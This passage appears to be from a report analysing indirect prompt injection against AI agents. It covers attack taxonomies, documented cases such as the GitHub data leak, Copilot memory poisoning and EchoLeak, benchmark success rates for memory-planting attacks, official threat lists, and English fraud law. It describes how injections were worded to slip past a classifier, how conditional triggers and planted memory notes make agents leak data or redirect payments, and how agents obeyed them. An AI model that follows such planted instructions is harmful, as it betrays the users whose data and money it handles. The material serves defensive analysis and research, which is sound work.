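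The effect depends on the model and the wording. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email test, a false claim of authority made little difference to Llama 3.3 70B. When Graves's hidden messages also included a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions, obedience fell from 32.0% to 23.9% in Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% in GPT-5.2, but rose from 43.7% to 59.6% in Claude Sonnet 4.

Models have an advantage over people with hidden text. The model listed the white lettering on Saxton's page, which no resident could have warned anyone about. Some models also resist familiar attacks well. When Ye and colleagues hid a fake user command in a web page, it succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model they tested except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. This resistance can be narrow, though, since adding imitation reasoning to the same command raised the success rates to between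 56% and 70%. None of these tests gave people the same material, so they don't establish that models are harder to fool than people.

The table sets out how each assumption fares for models and what a definition of misleading text needs as a result.

| Assumption about the reader | Does it hold for models? | Evidence | What the definition needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees what the page displays | No, where software extracts the text | Direct, but the two worked examples are small | Judge the text the agent received |
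| Can tell who is speaking from layout and labels | Only partly; explicit markers help | Strong, from several kinds of test | Count style as a possible false claim about source |
| Is unaffected by unreadable text | Not if the agent can decode it | Good for invisible characters, indirect for foreign languages | Judge readability for the agent and its tools |
| Ignores stray lines | Often not | Good, though the effect of model size is disputed | Include false implications about the extent of the task |
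| Can check with someone | Only if the software allows it, and agents often don't | Indirect | Don't assume that a checkable claim is harmless |
| Differs from other readers | Not between copies; partly between models | Good, from reruns of successful attacks | Name the model and give a rate over repeated runs |
| Is affected only while reading | Not if the agent saves notes | Thin | Include harm in later sessions |
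| Responds to authority and pressure | Often, but it varies by model | Mixed | Keep false authority and pressure as warning signs |

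## Classifying attacks by task and system

Damianakis and Psounis sort injections by how the attacker writes them, so an analyst needs only the attack text to classify one. A firm that wants to protect a payment agent also has to consider what the agent was doing when it read the text and what its software allows it to do. Chang and colleagues label an injected instruction together with the user's task and the system, because the same sentence can be an attack under one request and a legitimate step under another.

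Their scheme covers indirect injection and has nine dimensions, each with two labels. They included a dimension only if the others could not fully express it and if changing its label would matter to a defence, for instance by changing what the defence must observe or where it must intervene.

### The nine distinctions

| Dimension | The two labels | What it changes for a defender | What a labeller needs besides the text |
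|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | The system's policy treats the source as untrusted, or as trusted | Restrictions on untrusted sources do not stop an attack from a trusted one | The trust policy |
| Fragmentation | One text contains the whole attack, or several texts each supply a part | A filter that checks texts one at a time may find each part harmless | Nothing |
| Visibility | The user can see the text in a given view, or cannot | People can reject only what the review screen shows them | What that view displays |
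| Interpretability | A reviewer can read the text directly, or has to translate or decode it | The model may understand a text that the reviewer or detector does not | The reviewer's languages and skills |
| Conditionality | The instruction always applies, or only if a stated condition is met | A test that never meets the condition will miss the attack | Nothing |
| Agent state | The attack is a one-off, or asks for a lasting change to memory, preferences, skills or settings | Deleting the original text does not undo the change | Whether the agent keeps anything between tasks |
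| Topic relation | The attack is unrelated to the user's task, or changes information or actions within it | On-topic attacks are harder to tell from legitimate content | The user's request |
| Intended effect | The attack changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content | A check on which tools the agent calls will miss a wrong account number | The request and the available tools |
| Original task | The attack leaves the task undone or wrong, or lets it finish correctly | A correct answer to the user does not rule out a harmful side effect | The user's request |

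Only fragmentation, interpretability and conditionality depend mainly on the text. Even interpretability varies with the reviewer, since only some bookkeepers would need a line of Chinese translated. A labeller who knows how the system works can sometimes choose a label without reading the text. For example, no text can make a lasting change to an agent that keeps nothing between tasks.

MELON can miss conditional instructions. This defence runs the agent again with the user's task masked and compares its behaviour in the two runs. If the agent makes the same payment both times, the instruction to pay probably came from the document. But an instruction that applies only when the user asks for a payment may do nothing in the masked run, so the payment would not appear in both.

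The intended effect matters most for designs that separate planning from reading, where one model can call tools but receives no third-party text, and another reads that text but has no tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an injection cannot add a tool call in these designs, but it can make the second model's answer wrong, and the plan will use that answer. The design would stop a payment that nobody requested, but it could still send a requested payment to the wrong account.

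The labels for agent state, intended effect and original task describe what the attacker designed the text to do, because labels based on results would vary from run to run. For example, if an attack is meant to leave a summary intact but a weak model gets distracted and never finishes it, Chang and colleagues still label the attack as preserving the task and recommend reporting the result separately. Otherwise, a benchmark's range of attacks would appear to depend on the model tested. However, labellers have to infer the attacker's aim.

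### One invoice line in four situations

Suppose the invoice visibly includes the fraudster's line asking AI assistants to pay into a new account. In the starting case, the bookkeeper asks for a summary, the system treats all outside email as untrusted, and the agent has a payment tool but no memory. The table applies the scheme's definitions to this case and to three others that each change one detail.

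| Situation | Source label | Agent state | Intended effect | Original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Untrusted | One-off | Changes actions | Preserved |
| The bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the invoice | Untrusted | One-off | Changes content only | Disrupted |
| The system trusts the sender | Trusted | One-off | Changes actions | Preserved |
| The agent has a memory | Untrusted | One-off | Changes actions | Preserved |

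The other labels stay the same. The line is a single piece of visible, readable text with no condition. It is also on-topic, though that is debatable in the summary cases because paying an invoice is different from summarising it.

When the bookkeeper asks for a payment, two labels change. The agent is now supposed to use the payment tool, so the line only changes the account number. The task also fails, because the supplier never gets the money. A rule against unrequested payments would stop the fraud in the starting case but not in this one.

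An attack's classification changes by one label when the agent trusts the sender. If a fraudster has broken into a trusted supplier's mailbox, restrictions on untrusted email no longer help. The agent still has no authority to pay, because trusting a source does not authorise every instruction that comes from it.

Giving the agent a memory changes no labels, because the instruction in the line is to make a single payment, not to keep a lasting record. The agent might still save a note that the supplier has changed banks, but the labels don't cover actual effects. If the line also included an instruction to remember the new account, the agent-state label would change. The software might then treat the saved note as trusted in a later session, even though it came from a stranger.

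### Six documented attacks

Chang and colleagues applied the scheme to six attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products. They chose cases that differed from one another, so the table does not show how common each type is. The second column lists any less common labels from the first six dimensions.

| Attack | Less common labels | Topic | Intended effect | Original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
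| A GitHub issue read by a coding agent | None | On-topic | Changes actions | Preserved |
| Invisible text in a Claude skill, a reusable set of instructions | Trusted source, hidden | Off-topic | Changes actions | Disrupted |
| A spreadsheet cell read by a command-line assistant | Conditional | Off-topic | Changes content only | Disrupted |
| An encoded command in a PDF of set-up steps for Claude | Needs decoding | On-topic | Changes actions | Preserved |
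| A document that plants a note in Microsoft Copilot's memory | Conditional, changes agent state | Off-topic | Changes content only | Preserved |
| Two web pages read by Devin, a coding agent | Several texts | Off-topic | Changes actions | Disrupted |

Some labels are debatable. Chang and colleagues label the invisible skill text as directly readable because a person can read it once software has revealed it, but revealing it takes decoding, which arguably fits the other label. Content-only attacks can also be serious. In the spreadsheet case, the model only wrote text, but the terminal window displaying it interpreted part of it in a way that sent customer data out.

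#### The GitHub issue

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes a demonstration of the GitHub attack using Claude 4 Opus. The user had a public code project and several private ones. Anyone can post a problem report, called an issue, on a public project, so the attacker posted one containing instructions for an agent.

The user then asked the agent to look through the public project's open issues. After reading the attacker's issue, the agent fetched information from the private projects and published it in a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read it. The leaked information included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

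The attack worked even though none of the less common labels apply to it. It was on-topic because reading private projects and proposing changes are ordinary steps in GitHub work. The Claude app asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow all calls.

GitHub could not fix this alone, because its own software worked as intended. As one remedy, Invariant Labs proposes limiting the agent to one project per session, a rule that does not depend on recognising the attack text. The company sells a product that enforces the rule.

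#### The Copilot memory

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* is a security researcher's account of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In the memory attack, the user uploads what appears to be a biography of Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. Copilot writes a normal summary, then asks whether it was helpful. Either "yes" or "no" meets the condition in the attacker's instruction, and Copilot saves a note to its long-term memory.

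The note falsely describes the attacker's wishes as the user's preference. In later conversations, whenever the user enters a password or code, Copilot follows the note and displays a page that sends the secret to the attacker's server.

Limiting what Copilot could read in one session would not have prevented the leak, because the user typed the secret in later. Microsoft had switched the memory on by default for businesses, and according to its documentation in April 2026, memory changes left no entries in the audit log. The visible sign of a change was a small "Memory updated" notice. Embrace The Red reports that Microsoft fixed the memory attack in December 2025 and closed the route for sending data out in March 2026.

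### Attacks that persist in memory

Microsoft patched a similar flaw in the consumer version of Copilot on 18 August 2026. According to the United Nations University, the planted instructions survived password changes, sign-outs and a switch to another device. The only reliable way to remove them was to review and reset Copilot's memory settings by hand.

A memory attack succeeds only if the agent saves the attacker's note, retrieves it during a later task and acts on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured these steps separately, using documents designed to plant invented facts about the user, such as a preferred brand or a rule for handling files. The first two columns give the share of attempts in which the model saved the note. The last column gives the share of related tasks in which the agent acted on a retrieved note, in a separate test where the notes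 were already in memory.

| Model | Saved a note about preferences or beliefs | Saved a note about the agent's actions | Acted on a retrieved note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved notes about actions, but it usually followed them once they were in its memory. With all three steps combined, attacks on the agents' actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model. On unrelated tasks the rate was at most 5%, partly because the software seldom retrieved the notes.

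An automated search had refined the attack texts in the table. With a cruder attack, a fake user review added to the document, the two GPT models saved either kind of note less than 5% of the time. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer notes when Pulipaka and colleagues changed the surrounding software to set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

Coding agents may be harder to attack this way. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. They found it difficult to use outside text to make the agents overwrite their memory files, but instructions already in those files could affect current and future sessions.

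A planted note can also take effect only when the user raises a particular subject. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) sent an email assistant a message that planted an instruction to forward anything the user later said about subjects such as health or money. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still worked 80% to 100% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% on GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory. These figures are closer to worst-case than typical, because the attacker knew the system prompt, the memory design and the tools, and could refine the email over up to 40 rounds.

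Defences that check tool results can miss such a note, because the software later puts it in the system prompt, which models are trained to trust. Das and colleagues tested defences for the memory itself. In one set-up with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack succeeded 85% of the time and the assistant completed 99% of its ordinary tasks. Saving only the user's own messages cut attack success to 5% and task completion to 89%. Blocking all outgoing messages once untrusted text had entered a session cut attack success to 0%, but task completion fell to 71% because the assistant could no longer read an email and answer it without the user's help. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also found that existing injection defences gave incomplete protection, with memory attacks succeeding 50.5% of the time on average across two agents.

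*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains the example closest to the invoice. An imported note tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient in expense summaries. The agent saves this as a rule, somebody deletes the note, and a later summary still names the attacker's company. Across four combinations of agent and model, saved rules from outside text redirected 59% to 76% of later decisions. In 56% of cases on average, the agent made the attacker's choice, finished the user's task and behaved normally throughout.

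Those rates cover only cases in which the agent had already saved the rule. The first task also included an explicit request to adopt a working convention, so the study doesn't measure how often agents save a stranger's rule unprompted.

### What nine benchmarks leave out

Chang and colleagues used their scheme to label the attacks in nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo (which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging work), the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, and the memory tests by Pulipaka and Das and their colleagues. Most of the benchmarks concentrated on visible, readable, one-off attacks that had no conditions and were contained in a single text. The rarer types came mainly from benchmarks designed to study them.

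A large benchmark can still cover a narrow range of attacker goals. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 different attack texts from a public contest, but only four scenarios define the attacker's goals.

To find missing combinations, they took the dimensions two at a time. Nine dimensions make 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of labels:

36 × 4 = 144

No benchmark covered 19 of the 144 combinations (13.2%). Of the 36 combinations that join two of the less common labels, 15 (41.7%) were missing from every benchmark. The Copilot attack has two of these less common labels, because it was conditional and changed the agent's memory.

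The 13% figure probably understates the gap, because a combination counts as covered if a single benchmark includes it, however few examples that benchmark contains. The count also ignores combinations of three or more labels, and the scheme allows 512 complete sets of labels. Some gaps are easy to fill, since a tester can encode an existing attack without rebuilding anything, but memory attacks usually need a new test environment.

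#### Labelling by machine

Chang and colleagues then had four models label 1,049 cases and compared the results with human labels. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Agreement was complete on fragmentation and interpretability, but fixed rules assigned those labels, so this result does not measure the models' judgement. On topic relation and the original task, the three newer models generally agreed with the human labels more often than GPT-5.4-mini did, especially in the banking cases. The researchers did not test the source label because the pipeline left it out.

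In one disagreement, a user asked an agent to pay a bill, while the injected text ordered a separate transfer that would reveal one of the user's subscriptions. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled the attack on-topic because both tasks were payments, but the human label was off-topic because the transfer had a different purpose. The paper describing the scheme suggests that companies write their own rules for what counts as the same topic, which would make labels more consistent within a company but harder to compare between companies.

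#### Forty modified cases

To test whether the gaps matter, the same researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 40 attacks from AgentDojo's office tasks. Each new version was conditional, on-topic and aimed only at the content of an authorised action. The model could change the user's task as well as the attack.

None of the 40 original attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna without any added defence, but 17.5% of the modified ones did. The success rate rose from 5% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 0% to 45% for GPT-4o mini.

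With defences added to GPT-5.6 Luna, the modified attacks succeeded 20% of the time against MELON and 7.5% of the time against each of two others: a small trained detector and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected instructions. The agent completed 90% of the users' tasks with PromptArmor and 40% with the detector. With CaMeL, which separates planning from reading, 2.5% of the attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 27.5% of the tasks.

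With 40 cases and one run of each, a single success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, so the difference between MELON and no defence is one case. The original and modified versions also had different goals and success criteria. The experiment is good evidence that a defence can score perfectly on familiar attacks and still have weaknesses, but it can't show which of the three changed labels caused the difference in results.

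### Weaknesses of the scheme

Using only two labels per dimension can hide important differences. An attack that adds a payment and also falsifies the total in the summary gets only the label for changing actions. A firm that blocks the payment may think it has dealt with the attack, although the summary is still wrong. The label "trusted" may also cover both a colleague and a supplier whose mailbox has a weak password.

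The source label also requires a stated trust policy, which many systems may not have. Chang and colleagues marked the label as unknown for AgentDojo and for the competition by Dziemian and colleagues because neither specifies which sources the agent should trust.

None of the nine dimensions records whether the text is false, which is the most serious omission for the study of deception. A thief's open order to pay and the same order falsely attributed to the finance director can receive identical labels. This is because the labelling instructions tell the model to separate the attacker's main aim from "supporting deception" such as cover stories. The scheme also does not cover a forged account number with no instruction attached, because it labels only injected instructions.

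Whether an attack relies on falsehood would probably meet the scheme's own conditions for a new dimension. None of the existing nine captures it, and it changes what a defence has to check, because spotting an order is different from verifying who owns an account. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. ChatGPT, used as a detector, caught 85% of memory attacks worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as descriptions. Descriptions can be true, but a false claim planted in memory would often be worded as one. A labeller could ask whether the attack relies on the agent believing something false, and use the behavioural test for false belief in doubtful cases.

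### When to use it

Classifying attacks by wording is better when only the text is available, as with a collection of suspicious web pages whose future readers are unknown. It also suits people who build filters, since a filter may receive a passage without the user's request.

Chang and colleagues' scheme is more useful for choosing defences and judging claims about them. A firm whose agent pays invoices from established suppliers needs protection against attacks from trusted mailboxes and against changes to the content of payments it has authorised. If the agent has a memory, the firm also needs controls on what the agent saves. The firm could learn little about these risks from a low attack success rate in a test that used only one-off orders from unknown senders.

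## Official threat lists and sorting by harm

Companies need shared labels to compare attacks or report them to one another. Several public bodies publish lists that cover prompt injection, but each list has a different purpose and divides attacks differently. None has a general category for attacks that deceive the agent.

### What each list is for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a taxonomy that gives researchers and officials a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. In the March 2025 edition, as Damianakis and Psounis summarise it, NIST sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal and the access required. The goal may be to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, expose private data or enable misuse. Direct injection requires only the ability to query the model, while indirect injection requires control of something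 the model reads.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks the ten main risks for developers who build applications on language models. Prompt injection has come first in every edition since 2023, including the one dated 4 August 2026. The 2026 entry, LLM01:2026, describes an injection by where it enters, how it spreads and how it is encoded. An injection may enter through direct input, retrieved content, tool output or saved memory. It may work in one step or several, persist across sessions or copy itself from agent to agent.

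OWASP's separate list for agents, released in December 2025, covers the risks of agent applications, not kinds of attack text. Its first entry is agent goal hijack, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or extracting data. Defenders can use it to describe an attack as a sequence of steps. In the August 2026 release, prompt injection is technique AML.T0051, with direct, indirect and triggered versions.

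Two older systems, CVE and CWE, cover all kinds of software. A CVE number identifies one flaw in a product, so that the vendor and its customers can refer to the same one. CWE catalogues the types of weakness that lead to such flaws. One of its entries, CWE-1427, covers software that fails to neutralise input used in a language model's prompt.

### EchoLeak under each list

In June 2025, the security company Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email that Copilot would later retrieve automatically. The email could cause Copilot to leak private data through its reply, even if the employee clicked on nothing.

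The email's instructions read like routine steps for its human recipient and never mentioned AI. The email also asked the reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons. According to Damianakis and Psounis, this wording got the email past a classifier Microsoft used to catch injections.

The CVE number in this table is official. The other rows apply each list's categories to the attack.

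| List | Label for EchoLeak | What the label records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Privacy compromise through indirect prompt injection | The attacker's aim and the access required | How the email was worded |
| OWASP LLM01:2026 | Indirect injection through retrieved content; single-shot, plain text | The route, and the absence of any encoding | Whom the email appeared to address |
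| OWASP list for agents | Agent goal hijack | The change in what Copilot was doing | The route and the wording |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then data leakage | The order of the steps | The false compliance reason |
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | The product and the fault to fix | Whether the method would work on other products |
| CWE | CWE-1427 is the closest entry | The type of weakness in the software | The attacker's aim and the wording |

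OWASP's "plain text" label comes closest to describing the wording. But the same label would apply to an email that openly ordered an AI assistant to hand over data, and a filter trained on such orders would probably catch that email. The labels therefore omit the disguised wording that got this email past Microsoft's filter.

They also omit whether the email deceived anyone. It was written to look like ordinary correspondence, and the compliance reason was a pretext. But Copilot might have followed the same steps with no reason given, so it may not have acted on a false belief. The request for silence could also have kept the employee from learning about the email.

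A CVE number also requires a fault in a product. If a fraudster adds a false account number to an invoice, and the agent and the payment software both work as designed, the attack may not qualify for one.

### Why the lists disagree

Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 taxonomies, standards and sets of labels for prompt injection and jailbreaks, published between 2022 and September 2026. They extracted 1,488 categories and checked which ones describe how an attack text is written:

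779 about wording + 709 about something else = 1,488

The 709 cover matters such as the attacker's goal, the delivery route, the stage of the attack, or the method used to find a text that works. NIST, OWASP and MITRE each classify attacks by different criteria and share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection, so a company that files an incident under one list can't reliably translate the label into another list's terms.

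Many schemes also sort attacks by more than one principle. NIST has a category called "inhibiting capabilities", named for an effect, and another called "execution triggers", for strings of characters that attackers find by automated search. One attack could fit both, so two analysts could classify it differently even if they agree on every fact about it.

Schemes that do sort attacks by wording use different categories. HackAPrompt, which grew out of a 2023 competition, has 29 techniques, while the scheme by Liu, Jia and colleagues has five. Wang and colleagues put most handwritten attacks under one heading, "manual template".

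These choices leave gaps. Only eight of the 29 schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compare in most detail have a category for text that imitates a trusted format, such as a fake system message. ATLAS has one, but NIST and OWASP do not. Such imitation appeared in 76% of 4,000 attack texts sampled from LLMail-Inject, the contest to attack a defended email assistant, compared with 35% of templates from ordinary benchmarks. The sample over-represents attempts that got the assistant to send an email, so 76% may not be typical even of that contest.

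The split between 779 and 709 is also inexact, because Damianakis and Psounis sorted the categories themselves, in support of their own scheme based on wording. A list with many narrow categories also adds more to the count than one with a few broad ones. Their evidence gives some support to OWASP's emphasis on delivery. In the 13 disclosed incidents they analysed, attackers often used simple wording and put much of their ingenuity into getting the text to the model or hiding it from people.

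### Sorting by purpose

Another option is to sort attacks by what the text asks an agent to do. In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint both did this for instructions they found on public web pages.

Google searched Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. It first used software to find pages with phrases common in known injections. It then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the document, and people reviewed the results. A search for phrases alone would have been misleading, because most of the matches were harmless, including research papers and security articles about prompt injection.

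The table lists the six purposes Google found and shows how *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, a Help Net Security news report on the two studies, grouped them.

| Purpose | Example | Google | Help Net Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | Change the assistant's tone | Harmless | Harmless |
| Guidance | Add useful context to a summary | Benign | Harmless |
| Search manipulation | Promote one business over others | Not labelled malicious | Malicious |
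| Deterring agents | Send the agent to a page that never finishes loading | Not labelled malicious | Malicious |
| Theft | Hand over private data | Malicious | Malicious |
| Destruction | Delete the user's files | Malicious | Malicious |

The line between helpful and malicious instructions can be thin. Google notes that guidance for summaries would become malicious if it added misinformation or tried to redirect users to another site. A business that tells an assistant to recommend it might be giving helpful guidance or acting maliciously, depending on whether the recommendation is honest.

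#### The 32% rise

Google repeated its scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google counts only theft and destruction as malicious, so readers relying on the news report's grouping would wrongly think the figure included search manipulation.

Google gives no counts, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in snapshot size. The archive leaves out most social media, and the search would have missed injections with unusual phrasing.

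Other evidence suggests that injections of any kind are rare on the web. Damianakis and Psounis report that *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found just over 12,000 injections in a scan of 1.2 billion URLs, or about one per 100,000. Google found few attempts at theft and no significant number of advanced attacks. Its 32% figure is reasonable evidence that more people are experimenting with malicious injections, but it does not measure how many agents obeyed them or how much anyone lost.

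#### What a text reveals about its author

Forcepoint's examples came from live websites. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes such sites as a way to attack agents without interacting with them directly. One instruction to agents was to credit a particular consultant with the page's content and recommend his services. Others were to provide a secret key, delete files, or make a payment.

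The payment text included a PayPal link, a fixed $5,000 amount and every step of the transaction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports Sewani's argument that this much detail showed the text was an attack meant for immediate use, not a probe. The detail is some evidence of intent, but a tester checking whether an agent would complete a payment would need to supply the same information.

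Google labels commands to delete files malicious because of what they would do, not because of the motive behind them. It thinks most of them came from individual site owners who were experimenting or playing pranks. Its example of attempted data theft, also labeled malicious, came from a site owner running an experiment.

EchoLeak raises the same problem. Its text was a request for private data, so it belongs under theft, but security researchers disclosed it to expose a flaw. A classifier can usually identify the requested effect from the text, but identifying the motive often requires other evidence, such as who owns the site, where the money would go, or whether the same text appears elsewhere. Forcepoint found templates shared across several domains and considered them a sign of organised tooling, though Help Net Security reports that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated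 campaign.

The likely harm depends on both purpose and the agent's tools. For example, Sewani considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise.

An attack's purpose also does not show whether it relies on deception. The text that requested a secret key did so openly. A milder text claimed that the copyright owner had expressly forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. Infosecurity Magazine calls that claim false, but if the site's owner wrote it, it may accurately state the owner's wishes, whatever its legal force. Sorting by purpose would put the key request in the more serious category, even though the copyright notice is the only one of the two that may contain a lie.

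### Whether any scheme names deception

ATLAS comes closest of the official lists to naming deception. One of its techniques covers text that misrepresents its source because it is forged to look like a document from a retrieval database. Another covers the manipulation of trusted parts of an answer, such as citations, but this deceives the user rather than the agent.

NIST's category "inhibiting capabilities" includes telling a model that it is not allowed to use a certain software interface. That statement could be a lie, but the category is named only for the effect. Damianakis and Psounis found no category or example in OWASP's LLM01:2026 based on false reasons or social pressure.

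Some research schemes in their comparison use the word "deception". The February 2026 jailbreak taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a category called "context framing and deception". It includes fictional stories and requests nested inside other tasks, neither of which has to contain a false claim. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, have a category called "persuasion and deception", which also covers giving the model a persona. A 2024 scheme by Zeng and colleagues is more precise. It has separate entries for misrepresentation and false information among its 40 persuasion techniques, but it covers only jailbreaks.

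Wang and colleagues include attacks that depend on false data but name them by effect. In "parameter manipulation", false data changes a value that the agent passes to a tool. A forged account number fits this category well. In "branch divergence", invented facts change which of several actions the agent takes.

A deception label would separate attacks that the official lists group together. The NIST, OWASP and ATLAS lists, like the scheme by Chang and colleagues, would give a thief's payment order the same labels whether the thief sent it openly or in the finance director's name. Asking the finance director could expose the order only in the second case.

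The 13 incidents that Damianakis and Psounis analysed, all disclosed between 2024 and 2026, suggest that this distinction would be useful in practice. By their descriptions, the text in at least seven misrepresented something by imitating a trusted source, giving a pretext, or falsely describing the agent's situation. In one, a PDF contained the false claim that Anthropic's Claude was working in a security-testing environment. Most of the others used a plain order and depended on hiding it from people. The set is small and consists mainly of systems connected to tools, so it can't show how common deception is overall.

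### Hacking or social engineering

Security databases mostly treat these cases as hacking. EchoLeak has a CVE number, and so does a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot that let an injection run code. ATLAS also keeps case studies of incidents, including a 2024 attack on Slack's AI assistant and a 2026 attack on an agent called OpenClaw. In both, ATLAS lists the security company that demonstrated the attack as the "actor", so its case studies can't be used to count crimes.

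The OECD's incident monitor has a July 2026 entry on the fake Python documentation that instructed agents to buy a licence. The entry's title refers to agents manipulated into making fraudulent payments, which is closer to how people describe a scam.

These records are too few to establish a general practice, but the difference fits what each database collects. CVE exists so that vendors can fix faults, and a page that lies about a licence fee may succeed without exploiting any fault. The OECD monitor tracks harm, so it can include a scam whether or not any software was faulty.

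EchoLeak fits both descriptions, because Copilot had a gap through which data could leave and the email posed as ordinary correspondence. A database with a single field for the type of attack would have to leave one of these out. The omission matters to readers because Microsoft can close the gap in Copilot, but that patch won't help another company's agent recognise a false pretext.

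## Fraud law when a machine reads the false statement

A court has to decide whether someone who attacked an agent committed an offence, however a database labels the attack. Fraud is the obvious charge for a forged invoice line, but until January 2007 prosecutors in England relied mainly on offences that required the offender to deceive somebody, and most lawyers thought the one deceived had to be human.

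### How deception came to need a human mind

The classic definition of deception comes from *Re London and Globe Finance Corporation* (1903), where Mr Justice Buckley wrote that to deceive is "to induce a man to believe that a thing is true which ...". *The Fraud Act 2006* (2007), a law journal article, quotes this together with Lord Morris's remark in a 1973 case that a deception needs a person whom it deceives. Buckley also distinguished deceiving, which produces a state of mind, from defrauding, which uses deceit to produce an action. The House of Lords considered that passage in *Scott v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1974).

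In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Ray*, a man ordered a meal in a restaurant, decided not to pay, and left when he got the chance. By a bare majority, the House of Lords held that he had represented that he meant to pay by ordering the meal, and that this representation continued while he sat at the table. The waiter was human, so the Lords did not need to consider whether a representation made to a machine would have counted.

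*Davies v Flackett*, also from 1973, is cited for the rule that nobody can deceive a machine because it has no mind, although a published digest of the case adds that the rule may not apply under the Theft Acts. In *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1999), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, said the rule appeared to be settled but found little direct authority for it. That authority included a trial judge's 1972 ruling that jamming a parking meter with the ring from a beer can was not deception.

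In Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison, a 2004 extradition case about the misuse of other people's passwords, the High Court held that Davies was not authority for the rule that a machine cannot be deceived. The court did not need to settle the point, because the suspect had deceived people as well as a machine. A defence lawyer's article, *The Fraud Act 2006: Has It Had Any Impact?*, nevertheless cites Holmes for the rule. The rule seems to have rested more on agreement among lawyers than on any firm decision.

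Whether a machine could be deceived made little difference when the offender took goods. Putting a false coin in a vending machine was theft, just as breaking it open would have been. But there was no offence of stealing a service, and a person who used a false coin in a launderette's washing machine had not obtained the wash by deception. Parliament legislated for particular cases, such as parking meters, telephone services and false VAT documents. In forgery law, it provided that getting a machine to respond to a false document counts as getting a person to accept it.

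The focus on the victim's mind caused problems even when the victim was human. A shop that accepts a stolen credit card still gets its money from the card company, so the shop assistant may not care whether the customer has the right to use the card. The House of Lords held that such an assistant was deceived if they would have refused the card had they known the truth. Defence lawyers responded by cross-examining shop assistants to show that they had given the matter no thought.

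### What Parliament changed

In *Fraud* (2002), the Law Commission accepted that a machine "cannot believe a proposition to be true or false" and so cannot be deceived. Two years earlier, it had proposed widening the word "deception" to include machines. Responses to that proposal persuaded it that the change was artificial and would create new difficulties in ordinary cases with human victims.

The Law Commission also thought the falsehood was often irrelevant. Suppose one person uses somebody else's password to get into a website that sells information to subscribers, and another finds a way round the password screen. The Commission compared them to a person who puts a foreign coin in a vending machine and one who opens it with a screwdriver, and said it would be absurd to treat the two differently. It recommended one offence of fraud and another of obtaining services dishonestly, which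 would require no deception. It thought it a somewhat academic question whether anyone could make a misrepresentation to a machine.

In the Fraud Act 2006, Parliament created both offences and answered the academic question. Under section 2(5), a person may make a representation by submitting it to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", even without human intervention. In its explanatory notes, the Home Office gives the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. It says the wording is deliberately general so that it also covers older cases, such as a false letter that enters the postal system but never reaches a reader.

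The rest of the offence concerns the person who makes the statement. Somebody commits fraud under section 2 by dishonestly making a false representation and intending, by making it, to gain, to cause a loss or to expose another person to a risk of loss. The gain or loss need not happen. The Home Office notes that it also does not matter whether a merchant who takes a misused card is deceived. A prosecutor therefore does not need to prove that an AI agent had any belief. The maximum sentence is ten years.

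### The invoice under section 2

To convict the fraudster who added the line to the supplier's emailed invoice, a prosecutor in England would have to establish five things.

1. The line makes a representation. It states that the supplier has changed banks and implies that the supplier wrote it. Section 2 covers both express and implied representations.
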